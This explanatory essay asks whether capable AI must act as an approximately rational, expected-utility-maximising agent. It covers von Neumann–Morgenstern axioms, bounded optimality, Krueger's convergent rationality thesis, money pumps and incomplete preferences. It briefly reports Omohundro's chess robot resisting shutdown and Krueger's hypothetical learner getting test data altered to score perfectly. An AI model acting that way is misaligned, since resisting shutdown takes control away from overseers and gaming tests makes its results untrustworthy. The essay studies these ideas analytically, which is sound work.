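# Must a useful general AI behave as an approximately rational agent?

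## What does it mean to call an AI an approximately rational agent?

In economics and decision theory, a rational agent has consistent preferences among outcomes and beliefs about what its actions will lead to, and it picks the action that those preferences and beliefs favour. Economists have modelled people this way since the 1940s, and AI researchers adopted the idea early as a standard for machines. Much of the work on the dangers of AI assumes that any system able to do open-ended tasks across many fields will turn out to be at least roughly such an agent, whether or not its makers intended it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the traditional assumption among alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as humans intend, and argues against it.

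Who is right matters for assessing the risks of AI. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes what he calls the Misspecified Goal argument, which says that very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, so a system whose goals are even slightly wrong will end up working against people. This argument doesn't apply to a system that has no goals or doesn't make such plans, though Shah finds some of the other arguments for concern more compelling.

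Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed the field in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and found no unified definition of "rational agent." The most exact definition comes from expected utility theory.

### Preferences, lotteries and utility

A preference is a comparison between two options. A ⪯ B means that the agent finds B at least as choice-worthy as A, and A ~ B means that it is indifferent, so both A ⪯ B and B ⪯ A hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, while many economists identify it with the choices themselves. The economists' reading is easier to apply to a machine, but it hides any gaps in the agent's preferences, because an agent that must choose always picks something.

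A lottery is an option with uncertain results and a known probability for each. The notation {pA, (1 − p)C} stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. If u gives each outcome a number, its utility, then the expected utility of a lottery is the sum of those numbers, each weighted by its probability: EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences over lotteries amount to ranking them by expected utility. Four axioms pick them out:

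- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. For all A and B, either A ⪯ B or B ⪯ A.
- Transitivity: the comparisons line up in an order. If A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then A ⪯ C.
- Continuity: no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. If A ⪯ B ⪯ C, then for some probability p, {pA, (1 − p)C} ~ B.
- Independence: whatever two lotteries share makes no difference to how they compare. For any C and any p above 0, A ⪯ B exactly when {pA, (1 − p)C} ⪯ {pB, (1 − p)C}.

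Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u represents them, meaning that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. To construct u from the axioms, one assigns utility 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between each outcome in between and some gamble between the best and worst, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. By independence, each outcome in a lottery can be replaced with its equivalent gamble. This reduces any lottery to a single overall chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

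Suppose a delivery robot can cross town by two routes. The canal road always takes 30 minutes. The tunnel takes 20 minutes when it is clear, which is 80% of days, and 60 minutes when it is jammed. We set u(60 minutes) = 0 and u(20 minutes) = 1. Suppose the robot is indifferent between a certain 30-minute trip and a gamble with a 90% chance of a 20-minute trip and a 10% chance of a 60-minute trip. Then u(30 minutes) = 0.9. The tunnel's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the robot takes the canal road. The tunnel is faster on average (28 minutes), but this robot strongly prefers to avoid a 60-minute trip. If we rescale utility to run from 5 to 15, the canal road scores 14 and the tunnel 13, and the robot makes the same choice.

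Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. The continuity axiom implies that someone who wants $10 should accept a small enough risk of death to get it, which seems odd to anyone who would refuse every such gamble. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the same person would presumably cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent with intransitive preferences would find acceptable one by one, but that would leave it with less than if it had refused them all.

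The theorem takes the probabilities as given, but in real situations they rarely are. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage filled this gap with axioms under which an agent's preferences determine both a utility function and a set of probabilistic beliefs. The theorem also shows only that the agent's preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility. It doesn't imply that the robot stores the number 0.9 or multiplies anything.

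### What "approximately" allows

No real system satisfies the axioms across every choice it could face, because working out the best option takes time and computing power. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, raised this objection in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the all-knowing agent of economic theory with a kind of rational behaviour that is possible for creatures with limited information and limited brains. Chess was one of his examples. To find the best move by minimax, which works through the possible lines of play, a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon proposed "satisficing" instead, which means considering options until one meets a preset threshold, called the aspiration level, and then choosing it. A satisficing robot with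 a threshold of 35 minutes takes the first route it finds that meets the threshold, without checking whether there is a better one.

Satisficing describes how people often decide. It doesn't tell an engineer what the best limited machine would be, and this is the gap that Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), set out to fill. They begin with perfect rationality. Let f be a rule that maps everything an agent has perceived so far to an action, and let V(f, E) be the expected utility that f earns over a set of environments E. The perfectly rational agent follows

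f_opt = argmax over all f of V(f, E).

In most environments no physical machine can implement that rule, because the next event arrives before the calculation ends. A program can even be "calculatively" rational, sure to reach the right chess move in the end, and take 10⁵⁰ times too long about it. So Russell and Subramanian fix a machine M and maximise only over the programs l that M can run:

l_opt = argmax over programs l for M of V(l, M, E).

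A program that meets this condition is bounded-optimal. It does as well as anything could on that hardware.

One of their examples shows how far this can be from always finding the best answer. An agent has three decision procedures, with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. A deadline falls at random within the next 10 seconds, and the agent then acts on the best procedure it has completed. Running all three in order has an expected value of 0.25. Running only the highest-quality procedure has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because the deadline arrives first 70% of the time. Running only the 0.5-quality procedure has a higher expected value than that, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

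A boundedly optimal agent also need not have coherent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality quotes the psychologist Amos Tversky, who said that a method that violates transitivity may prove superior once one accounts for the effort of evaluating options. The best program for a limited machine could be a bundle of shortcuts that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The program also doesn't need an explicit utility function. Russell and Subramanian treat utility as part of the designer's statement of the problem, and the agent may or may not contain a copy of it.

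These are standards for building agents. Someone who meets a finished AI has another problem, which is to tell from its behaviour how close to rational it is. The usual tool is a model of noisy choice, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c rises with its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c)).

At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect maximisation. With values of 0.9 for the road and 0.8 for the tunnel, the delivery robot takes the road about 73% of the time at β = 10 and over 99% of the time at β = 50.

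MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a score. They fit the noisy-maximiser model to a system's behaviour and ask how much better it predicts that behaviour than a coin toss would. In their running example a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice. One that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. The drop from 0.69 to 0.19 is steeper than one might expect from a mouse that is right four times in five. (A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese.)

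On this account, an approximately rational agent is a system whose choices one can predict well, though not perfectly, by assuming that it has stable preferences and picks the actions it expects to satisfy them. This definition has two difficulties. First, real departures from rationality are often systematic. People overweight small probabilities and react to how a choice is worded, and as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, a model that adds only random noise will miss such patterns. Second, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a score like the mouse's shows only how well a chosen model fits a system. The mouse's behavior in the corridor is consistent with wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, but these goals would lead it to act differently elsewhere. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness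 objectively. That seems too strong as a reason to give up on prediction, which only needs a model that fits. But it does mean that whether a system is "approximately rational" always depends on which candidate goals and situations one considers, and that a good score in one range of situations is weak evidence about another.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who call an AI a rational agent usually mean that its preferences are coherent (they satisfy the four axioms), that it predicts and plans using a world model (information inside the system that can be used to predict the results of actions), and that it pursues outcomes in the wider world. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a goal-directed system as one "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". One would expect such a system to adapt when something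 blocks one way of reaching those outcomes. The three properties often occur together in humans, at least roughly, but they can occur separately.

Suppose a program compares airline tickets. Given any two tickets, or any two lotteries over tickets, it marks the one with the lower expected price. Its preferences are coherent: they are complete and transitive, and they satisfy continuity and independence, with utility equal to minus the price. Yet it forecasts nothing, since the user supplies the probabilities, and it does nothing to lower fares. On the measure of MacDermott and colleagues, a system has zero goal-directedness towards anything it cannot affect.

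A weather simulator predicts without ranking anything. Route-finding software also plans, but Shah uses Google Maps as an example of a system that is not goal-directed. It searches through possible journeys and shows the user a good one. The user decides what counts as good, which might be the fastest route today and one without tolls tomorrow. If the user stays at home, the software does nothing to get anyone to the destination.

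An AI could pursue something without planning. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger describes an AI something like "grey goo", which has no world model or planning procedure, only a set of responses extremely well suited to conditions on Earth. It would spread and displace whatever stood in its way. Its responses need not follow a consistent ranking, especially in conditions it never met while they were developing.

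People plan, run companies and win wars without fully coherent preferences. Many prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each, so by the independence axiom their preference should not change. The economist Maurice Allais published this paradox in the 1950s.

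So an argument for one of the three claims does not by itself support the others. For example, Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about coherence, while the Misspecified Goal argument depends on planning and pursuit.

### The convergent rationality thesis

Krueger wrote his post to name an idea that he thought people were arguing about without noticing. The convergent rationality thesis is that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable. Shah's summary was that they *must* become more rational, but Krueger found "must" too strong. He preferred to say that unbounded growth in capability drives unbounded growth in rationality, or in being "agenty".

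Krueger's test case is a supervised learner, a program trained on labelled examples and scored on new ones. Some examples are ambiguous, so better prediction alone can't usually bring it to 100% accuracy. But the learner could get a perfect score if someone altered the test data so that every example belonged to one class. A system that pursued accuracy as an outcome in the world would try to get the data altered in this way. In his experience, ordinary learning algorithms don't, even when they have the opportunity. On a strong version of the thesis, they would start to, given enough capacity and optimisation pressure.

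Krueger suspected that this strong version was false. He thought an imperfectly rational system might keep improving itself without ever crossing certain limits, just as repeatedly adding one never reaches infinity. A commenter argued the opposite, using the example of an agent that is rational except for an unshakeable belief that 51 is prime. If this agent builds a successor, it has no reason to build in the belief, because it expects any competent reasoner to discover the "fact" unaided. The successor then works out that 51 is 3 × 17 and does not share the error. Krueger thought such arguments rely on hidden assumptions about how the AI works internally. That seems right, because the agent in the example is already almost perfectly rational, and the question was how a system gets to that point.

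Krueger calls the thesis a crux because, after talking with many people on different sides of the debate about AI risk, he had found few concrete disagreements that did not reduce to values, timelines or bare intuition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about advanced AI, seemed to him to believe the thesis strongly, while machine-learning researchers often saw it as anthropomorphism. If the thesis is false, developers might be able to control a system by keeping it less than fully rational. If it is true, they could build a dangerous agent even if they all agreed not to and acted in good faith.

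This is also why he separated the thesis from the expectation that people will build goal-directed agents on purpose. He thought people's incentives to do so were the larger source of risk. But enough coordination could in principle remove those incentives, though not a tendency that comes with capability itself.

In his replies to Krueger's post, Shah said that "rational" seemed to mean the same as "goal-directed", or competently goal-directed, which would make the thesis a claim about convergent goal-directedness. He thought this was probably true, because people want things done and goal-directed systems are the only kind anyone knows how to build that will do them. Without the appeal to what people want, he was unsure what the thesis claimed and suspected it was false.

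Krueger answered that an agent can pursue a goal competently while considering only a narrow range of hypotheses. Such an agent is goal-directed but not very rational. According to the thesis, with enough computing power and experience it will tend to widen that range, perhaps by drawing on its surroundings. In a small precedent, OpenAI trained simulated robots with a controller that had no memory, and its researchers believed that in some cases the robot was using its arms to store information. If so, the robot got around a limit that its designers had built in. But this is weak evidence that agents become more rational without being trained to, because training rewarded whatever helped the robot move. Krueger granted that the thesis was not yet precise enough to agree or disagree with.

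## Would an AI with inconsistent preferences be exploited?

The best-known argument that capable AI will have coherent preferences starts from the premise that an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. The second premise is that advanced AI will avoid sure losses. The conclusion is that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms, and so will act as if it were maximising expected utility.

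### The argument from sure losses

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of the argument in a paper on the "drives" he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design. One was a tendency to approximate the rational agent of economics. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), a transcript of his lecture on the paper, describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever becoming better off by its own standards.

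Markets and natural selection put pressure on irrational behaviour because competitors gain by exploiting it, but only on the weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time. An AI that could examine and rewrite itself would also look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, and Omohundro expected it to have a reason to remove all of them, "if it is not too expensive".

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) makes a similar case without relying on self-modification. In one example, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget cares only about saving lives, but spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. He could save more lives by moving the money, so Yudkowsky calls his plan a dominated strategy, meaning that another available plan does strictly better.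 If no such rearrangement would help, the administrator's choices fit some consistent price per life, apart from complications with very large items. Yudkowsky holds that a large family of theorems follows this pattern, and that together they point to expected utility.

Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. His claim about advanced AI is partly about how it will look to people. If a powerful AI still makes circular choices somewhere because the problem is too hard for it, humans won't be able to see the circularity either, so it may make sense for them to treat the AI as coherent.

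Omohundro attributed the threat of exploitation to von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem. But the theorem only links the axioms to a utility function. It doesn't show that an agent loses anything by breaking an axiom, which takes a money pump argument. *AI prediction case study 5* also points out that it doesn't directly follow from the theorem that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser, since real agents can only be approximately rational.

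### Pumping an agent that looks ahead

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one unit to swap one item for another it prefers. It starts with A and 10 units. A trader offers C in exchange for A, and the agent pays, leaving it with 9 units. It then pays the trader to swap C for B, leaving 8 units, and B for A, leaving 7. The agent has A again but has lost three units, and the trader can repeat the same trades.

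*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) shows how someone might come to have such preferences. An academic in 1955 would give up a little pay to be an associate professor instead of an assistant professor, and a little more to be a full professor. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays so much more. If a dean charges him $20 for each change of contract, then after three changes he has paid $60 and is back on his original contract.

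These victims are myopic, meaning they treat each trade as if it were the last. A naive agent does slightly better. It picks a plan that looks good now, but doesn't consider whether it will follow through. For example, it may plan to stop at B but, once it has B, pay to move on to A.

A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards. If it knows the three offers are coming, it sees that it would accept the last one and end up with A and 7 units. So at the second offer it is choosing between C with 9 units and A with 7. It prefers C, so it refuses. At the first offer it is choosing between A with 10 units and C with 9, and it accepts. It has paid one unit for something it prefers to A, and nobody has exploited it.

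Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump, so he uses another one, the Upfront Money Pump, which he and Wlodek Rabinowicz had published earlier. The agent again starts with A and 10 units, and knows that the trader will make up to three offers:

1. The agent can pay one unit to keep A, and the trader goes away.
2. If it refuses, it can swap A for B at no charge.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap A for C at no charge.

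At the third offer the agent would take C. Refusing the second offer therefore means ending up with C, and since the agent prefers B to C, it would take B. Refusing the first offer therefore means ending up with B, and the agent prefers A with 9 units to that, so it accepts the first offer and pays. Yet if it had refused all three offers, it would have kept A and its 10 units.

Reasoning backwards like this often leaves unexplained why an agent should trust itself to choose sensibly after it has already made a mistake. The Upfront Money Pump avoids this problem because the agent's first choice ends the dealings. Gustafsson also extends the series of offers so that the agent pays over $1,000,000 for what it could have kept for free, if adding small bonuses to every option doesn't change its preferences.

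An agent might try to avoid the money pump by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and then sticking to that decision, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how this could work and rejects them all as replies to the money pump. If the agent refuses C at the last offer while still preferring it, it acts against its own preference. If it changes its preferences so that it no longer wants C, it has given up its cyclic preferences, which is what the money pump is meant to show it should do. If it makes itself unable to accept, it has used an option that the original problem didn't include. And if it cares about keeping to its plan for its own sake, Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because having made a plan is no reason to follow it.

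These replies are about what is rational, so they have less force as predictions of what machines will do. A developer could give a trading program a rule never to pay for what it already has. In the Upfront Money Pump, the program would refuse the first offer, then take B and keep its 10 units. By its own ranking it would have done better to pay, but the trader would get no money from it. Gustafsson builds a more elaborate pump, using gambles, against agents with a somewhat similar policy. A simple rule might therefore not stop a determined adversary, but a program can avoid many pumps without coherent preferences.

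### Risk and unknown odds

An agent can also be money-pumped if its preferences over sure things are consistent but its preferences over gambles violate independence. Yudkowsky uses a version of Allais's paradox with larger prizes. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is equivalent to a coin flip that gives the player nothing on heads and a choice between the first pair on tails.

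Now suppose a switch determines which prize is at stake, and it is currently set to the $1 million. Before the coin flip, the player pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble on $5 million. The coin lands tails, and the player, who now prefers the certain million, pays another penny to move the switch back. The player has spent two cents to leave the switch where it started. But a player who looked ahead would foresee the second payment and not make the first.

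In the same terms, Gustafsson's pump starts with the switch set to the $5 million gamble. Before the coin flip, the player can pay a penny to lock it there. A sophisticated player knows that if they don't lock it and the coin lands tails, they will switch to the certain $1 million. Leaving it unlocked therefore gives them a 50% chance of $1 million, which they like less than the 45% chance of $5 million they get by locking it. So they pay the penny, which they lose however the coin lands, even though they could have left the switch alone for free.

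In both of these cases the agent knows the probabilities. An AI working in the world often wouldn't, and a cautious one might treat unknown odds as a reason to hold back. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that this attitude also leads to sure losses. An agent might face two urns of red and black balls, knowing that half the balls in the first are red but nothing about the mix in the second. It can have a ticket that pays $100 if a ball drawn from one of the urns is a given color. An ambiguity-averse agent would rather have the ticket on the first urn, whether the color is red or black. No single probability fits both preferences. Preferring the first urn for red implies that the chance of red from the second is below one half, while preferring it for black implies that the chance of red from the second is above one half.

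Elga and Gustafsson's first step is to show that this agent will foreseeably change its mind. Suppose it is about to learn whether the two balls match in colour. If they match, the two red tickets pay in exactly the same cases, so it will be indifferent between them, and the same goes for the two black tickets. If they don't match, there are two possibilities:

- The agent would then prefer the second urn's red ticket to the first urn's. In that case it prefers the first urn's red ticket today, but will find the second urn's at least as good whatever it learns.
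- The agent would then find the first urn's red ticket at least as good. But with mismatched balls, that ticket pays exactly when the second urn's black ticket does, and the second urn's red ticket pays exactly when the first urn's black ticket does. So the agent will find the second urn's black ticket at least as good as the first urn's, though today it prefers the first urn's.

Either way, the agent now prefers some ticket X from the first urn to some ticket Y from the second, but it will find Y at least as good as X whichever answer it hears.

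The second step turns this reversal into a loss. The agent holds X with a $1 fee. A trader offers to let it keep X without learning anything, for another $1. If it refuses, it will learn whether the balls match, and can then swap X and its fee for Y. The agent foresees that it would swap, because by then it will consider Y at least as good as X, and therefore better than X with a fee. But for now it prefers X with $2 in fees to Y. So it pays the second dollar, when it could have kept X with only the $1 fee by refusing both offers.

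The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after learning, and that its tastes stay the same. It also assumes that the agent disregards payoffs in cases it has learned are impossible, that any fee makes an option worse, and that the agent still prefers X when X carries a small fee. The agent must also know what offers are coming and predict its own choices, although Elga and Gustafsson have a second pump for naive and myopic agents. A resolute agent could still avoid the pump. Elga and Gustafsson also acknowledge that showing ambiguity aversion to be irrational would require further argument, including a proof that suitable preferences without it are safe from pumps.

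### A violation with no sure loss

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales (2023) divides the argument about AI into three premises: that a money pump supports each axiom, that AI will avoid exploitation, and that knowing AI maximises expected utility would help people predict its behaviour. He rejects all three as stated, but thinks weaker versions may be defensible.

The first premise fails for the continuity axiom. Someone who violates this axiom by refusing any risk of death for a small gain will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of death, and the same penny to avoid a risk of one in a billion. A trader can therefore collect a fixed fee in return for almost nothing, though the payer does get something, and Gustafsson calls this only "almost" a money-pump argument. Bales thinks an AI could plausibly behave this way, for example if it gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely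 many people. This wouldn't necessarily make it easy to exploit. If a stranger promised infinite value in return for £100, the AI would still have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether the £100 could do more elsewhere.

One can reply by giving up continuity. Mathematicians have formal models of agents without it, and Gustafsson describes a decision rule that satisfies the other three axioms and can't be money-pumped for a sure loss. This seems a small concession for a forecast of AI behaviour, because an AI that broke only this axiom would still have a complete and consistent ranking to plan by. The premise would be weakened more if the money pump against incomplete preferences failed. Some philosophers think it does fail, but Bales suspects that it works.

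### The price of being exploitable

The second premise is that AI will avoid exploitation. The argument for it is that developers work to make their systems more competent, with help from AI itself, and weaker systems fail in the market. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should remove exploitability. Bales accepts that they will probably make AI less exploitable than it would otherwise be, but he doubts that they will remove every weakness.

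Company boards are one of his reasons. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards still decide by majority vote despite fierce commercial competition, presumably because such cycles do little harm in practice or because the benefits of voting outweigh the harm. One could answer that a board makes few decisions and has some control over what comes to a vote. An AI that handled thousands of deals a day with strangers would have less protection.

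To exploit an AI with inconsistent preferences, someone would have to know its preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to trade. If an AI had circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral could take advantage. Gustafsson doesn't claim that money pumps are likely. He thinks that whether an agent is rational can't depend on which offers it happens to get. This is a reasonable view of rationality, but it gives a developer no reason to spend money fixing a flaw that nobody will ever find.

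The best reply is that software may be much easier to exploit than a person. Anyone with a copy of an AI could question it thousands of times in private, find a circle in its preferences, and then use it against every other copy. Bales leaves open how much difference access to an AI's code would make.

A rough calculation shows that whether an AI should guard against money pumps can depend on how many times an exploiter can run one. Suppose the AI loses 3 units each time it goes round a pump, and one deal in 10,000 is with someone who knows how to run it. If the exploiter can run it only once, the average loss is 0.0003 units per deal. Checking whether each deal completes a circle of trades might take computing worth 0.001 units, in which case the AI does better to leave the flaw alone. But if the exploiter can run the pump 1,000 times before anyone notices, the average loss is 0.3 units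 per deal, and the check is worthwhile. An alarm that halts trading after two circuits would cut the loss to 0.0006 units, making the check unnecessary again. People seem to have such an alarm. Gustafsson mentions an empirical finding that they don't let themselves be pumped continuously. He takes this to support his argument, since people who revise their preferences to escape have learned its lesson. But they may have revised only the preferences that were exploited.

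Inconsistent preferences can also cause harm without an exploiter. Robert wastes money that could have saved lives although nobody is trying to cheat him, and an AI that ran a hospital or a factory with inconsistent priorities would waste money in the same way every day. This waste is a stronger argument for coherence than the money pump. Bales notes that events can lead an agent through a bad series of choices without any exploiter, but he thinks this justifies protection only against the series likely to arise.

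Consistent preferences give little protection against most real exploitation, which relies on lies, threats or better information. Someone who knows the stock market better than an AI can take its money even if its preferences satisfy every axiom. Developers might therefore protect it better by teaching it about finance than by making its preferences consistent. Bales concedes that developers with enough resources could do both, but he doubts they will have that much to spare.

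Maximizing expected utility also takes computation, as Herbert Simon pointed out. Some researchers argue that an agent that merely acts as if it had calculated every expected utility doesn't avoid this computation, because it must have solved the same problem somehow. The usual answer is that an AI can use a coarser description of the problem or an approximation. This is compatible with the claim that AI will be approximately rational, but an approximation can still leave weaknesses.

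The last drawback Bales describes bears on Omohundro's picture of an AI that repairs itself. Suppose an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A designs a successor with consistent preferences. The successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to swap C for A, which makes things worse by the first AI's standards. The first AI might still think the repair worthwhile if its circular preferences were costing it a lot, but it can't treat the repair as pure gain.

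Only a weaker version of this premise survives. Bales suggests that pressure to avoid exploitation will bring AI closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that it meets often and where someone might really exploit it. That seems right, but such an AI could be an approximately rational agent in its everyday work and still have circular preferences about things it has never had to choose between.

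### Predicting a maximiser

Bales argues that even if an AI acted as if it were maximising expected utility, this alone would not let us predict its behaviour, because any behaviour fits some utility function. To make predictions, we also have to limit which utility functions the AI might have. Bales suggests that research on current training methods might show what sort of goals AI is likely to acquire, or that there might be reasons to expect simple goals, which are easier to compute with. Either approach could make the third premise defensible, but most of the prediction would then come from the assumption about goals.

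Omohundro's lecture describes a chess-playing robot that resists when people try to turn it off, because a robot that is off plays no more chess. This follows if the robot wants to play or win as many games as it can. But a robot whose preferences were only about which move to make in a given position could be just as coherent, and it would have no reason to stop anyone from unplugging it.

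## Can an AI leave some options unranked without losing out?

Completeness is the most disputed of the four axioms. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, recalls that the mathematician Robert Aumann thought it perhaps the most questionable of them. An agent with incomplete preferences has gaps, pairs of options that it neither ranks nor counts as equally good. Such an agent can't be an expected utility maximiser, because a utility function gives every option a number and any two numbers can be compared. So if an AI can have gaps without losing anything, the threat of sure losses gives it no reason to become a maximiser.

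### Gaps and ties

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), shows how to tell a gap in someone's preferences from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. But suppose they are choosing between a Fabergé egg (A) and their long-lost wedding album (B), and prefer neither. Adding a dollar to the egg (A+) may not give them a preference between it and the album. In that case, they prefer A+ to A but have no preference between B and either of them. If having no preference meant equal utility, A and A+ would both have the same utility as B and therefore as each other, yet they prefer A+ to A.

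The test alone does not prove a gap, because an agent could count the album as exactly equal to both A and A+ while still preferring A+ to A. Its preferences would then be complete, but its indifference would not be transitive. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions under which arguments of this kind reveal a gap, and suggest that the pattern is a problem for rational choice only if the underlying preferences are complete.

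Gustafsson points out that an agent with complete preferences needs only a procedure that would rank any two options on request, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. An agent with a gap would run the procedure and still have no ranking, so merely not having compared two options yet isn't enough for a gap.

This can expose the agent to a money pump, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose the agent holds A+ (the egg and the dollar). A trader offers the album (B) for them, and since the agent has no preference between A+ and B, it may accept. The trader then offers the egg alone (A) for the album. The agent has no preference between B and A either, so it may accept again. It now has only the egg, though it could have kept the dollar too by refusing to trade.

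But the agent could also have refused either offer without going against any of its preferences. Gustafsson calls a pump like this non-forcing and thinks it is a poor way to make money, because the trader may end up swapping an album for an egg and a dollar.

### What the theorems prove

Thornley's target is the claim that "coherence theorems" show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility. He went through the theorems that people cite for this and found that none of them proves it:

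- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has nothing to do with dominated strategies, and neither do the similar theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey.
- Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses. If an agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets that is certain to lose. But this constrains only the agent's beliefs, and the same goes for Cox's theorem, which shows that degrees of belief meeting certain conditions behave like probabilities.
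- The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that no other policy dominates an agent's policy exactly when the policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every possible situation a chance. But it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley adds that Omohundro left completeness out when he tried to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities. Even Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they have no hold on an agent with gaps. (His pump against circular preferences doesn't depend on it.)

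Thornley's title overstates the case because it relies on a narrow definition of "coherence theorem", which requires a single result that leads from avoiding dominated strategies all the way to expected utility. Yudkowsky had written of a large family of theorems, and some of those on Thornley's list do show that a certain kind of incoherence leads to dominated choices. Any money pump argument also becomes a theorem once someone states its assumptions as premises. This objection doesn't affect Thornley's main point that a theorem that assumes completeness can't be a reason to expect it.

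His own proposal is that agents with gaps in their preferences should never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. An agent that gave up A+ for B will then refuse to swap B for A, because A is worse than A+. It keeps B, the album, which it doesn't consider worse than A+.

Thornley proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. It saw this choice coming and would have taken X if Y and Z were both worse, so at least one of them is not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the policy requires the agent to take Z. This doesn't go against its preferences, because if it preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity both would be worse than X.

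If the agent doesn't foresee its later options, the policy can rule out all of them. Suppose the agent trades A+ for the album, a fire destroys the album, and someone then offers the egg as consolation. Read literally, the policy forbids the agent both to accept the egg and to leave with nothing, because it turned down A+, which is better than either.

### Petersen's choice rule

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023) develops a fuller rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The rule applies to whole plans, which cover what the agent will do in every situation it foresees. Each time the agent chooses, it drops any plan that is worse than another plan still available, along with any plan it counts as equal to a dropped one. It then drops any plan that was worse than an alternative at an earlier point. It can follow any plan that remains.

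An agent that starts with A+ can keep it, trade once and stop at B, or trade twice and end with A. Ending with A is worse than keeping A+, so the agent rules out that plan. If it has traded once and is then offered A for B, it has no preference between the two, but it keeps B because it has already ruled out the plan that ends with A.

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss. An opportunistic agent meets a stricter standard. It never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even where its preferences would leave it free to do so. Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. He then proves that:

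- If nothing is left to chance, the agent is unexploitable even if it treats every trade as its last.
- A naive agent, which may not follow through on its plans, is opportunistic if it uses the rule. With chance events, this holds as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- A sophisticated agent, which predicts its own choices, is opportunistic under the rule even when that probability does depend on its plans.

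Looking back at earlier alternatives is essential. Petersen also shows that a sophisticated agent that skips this step may fail to be opportunistic.

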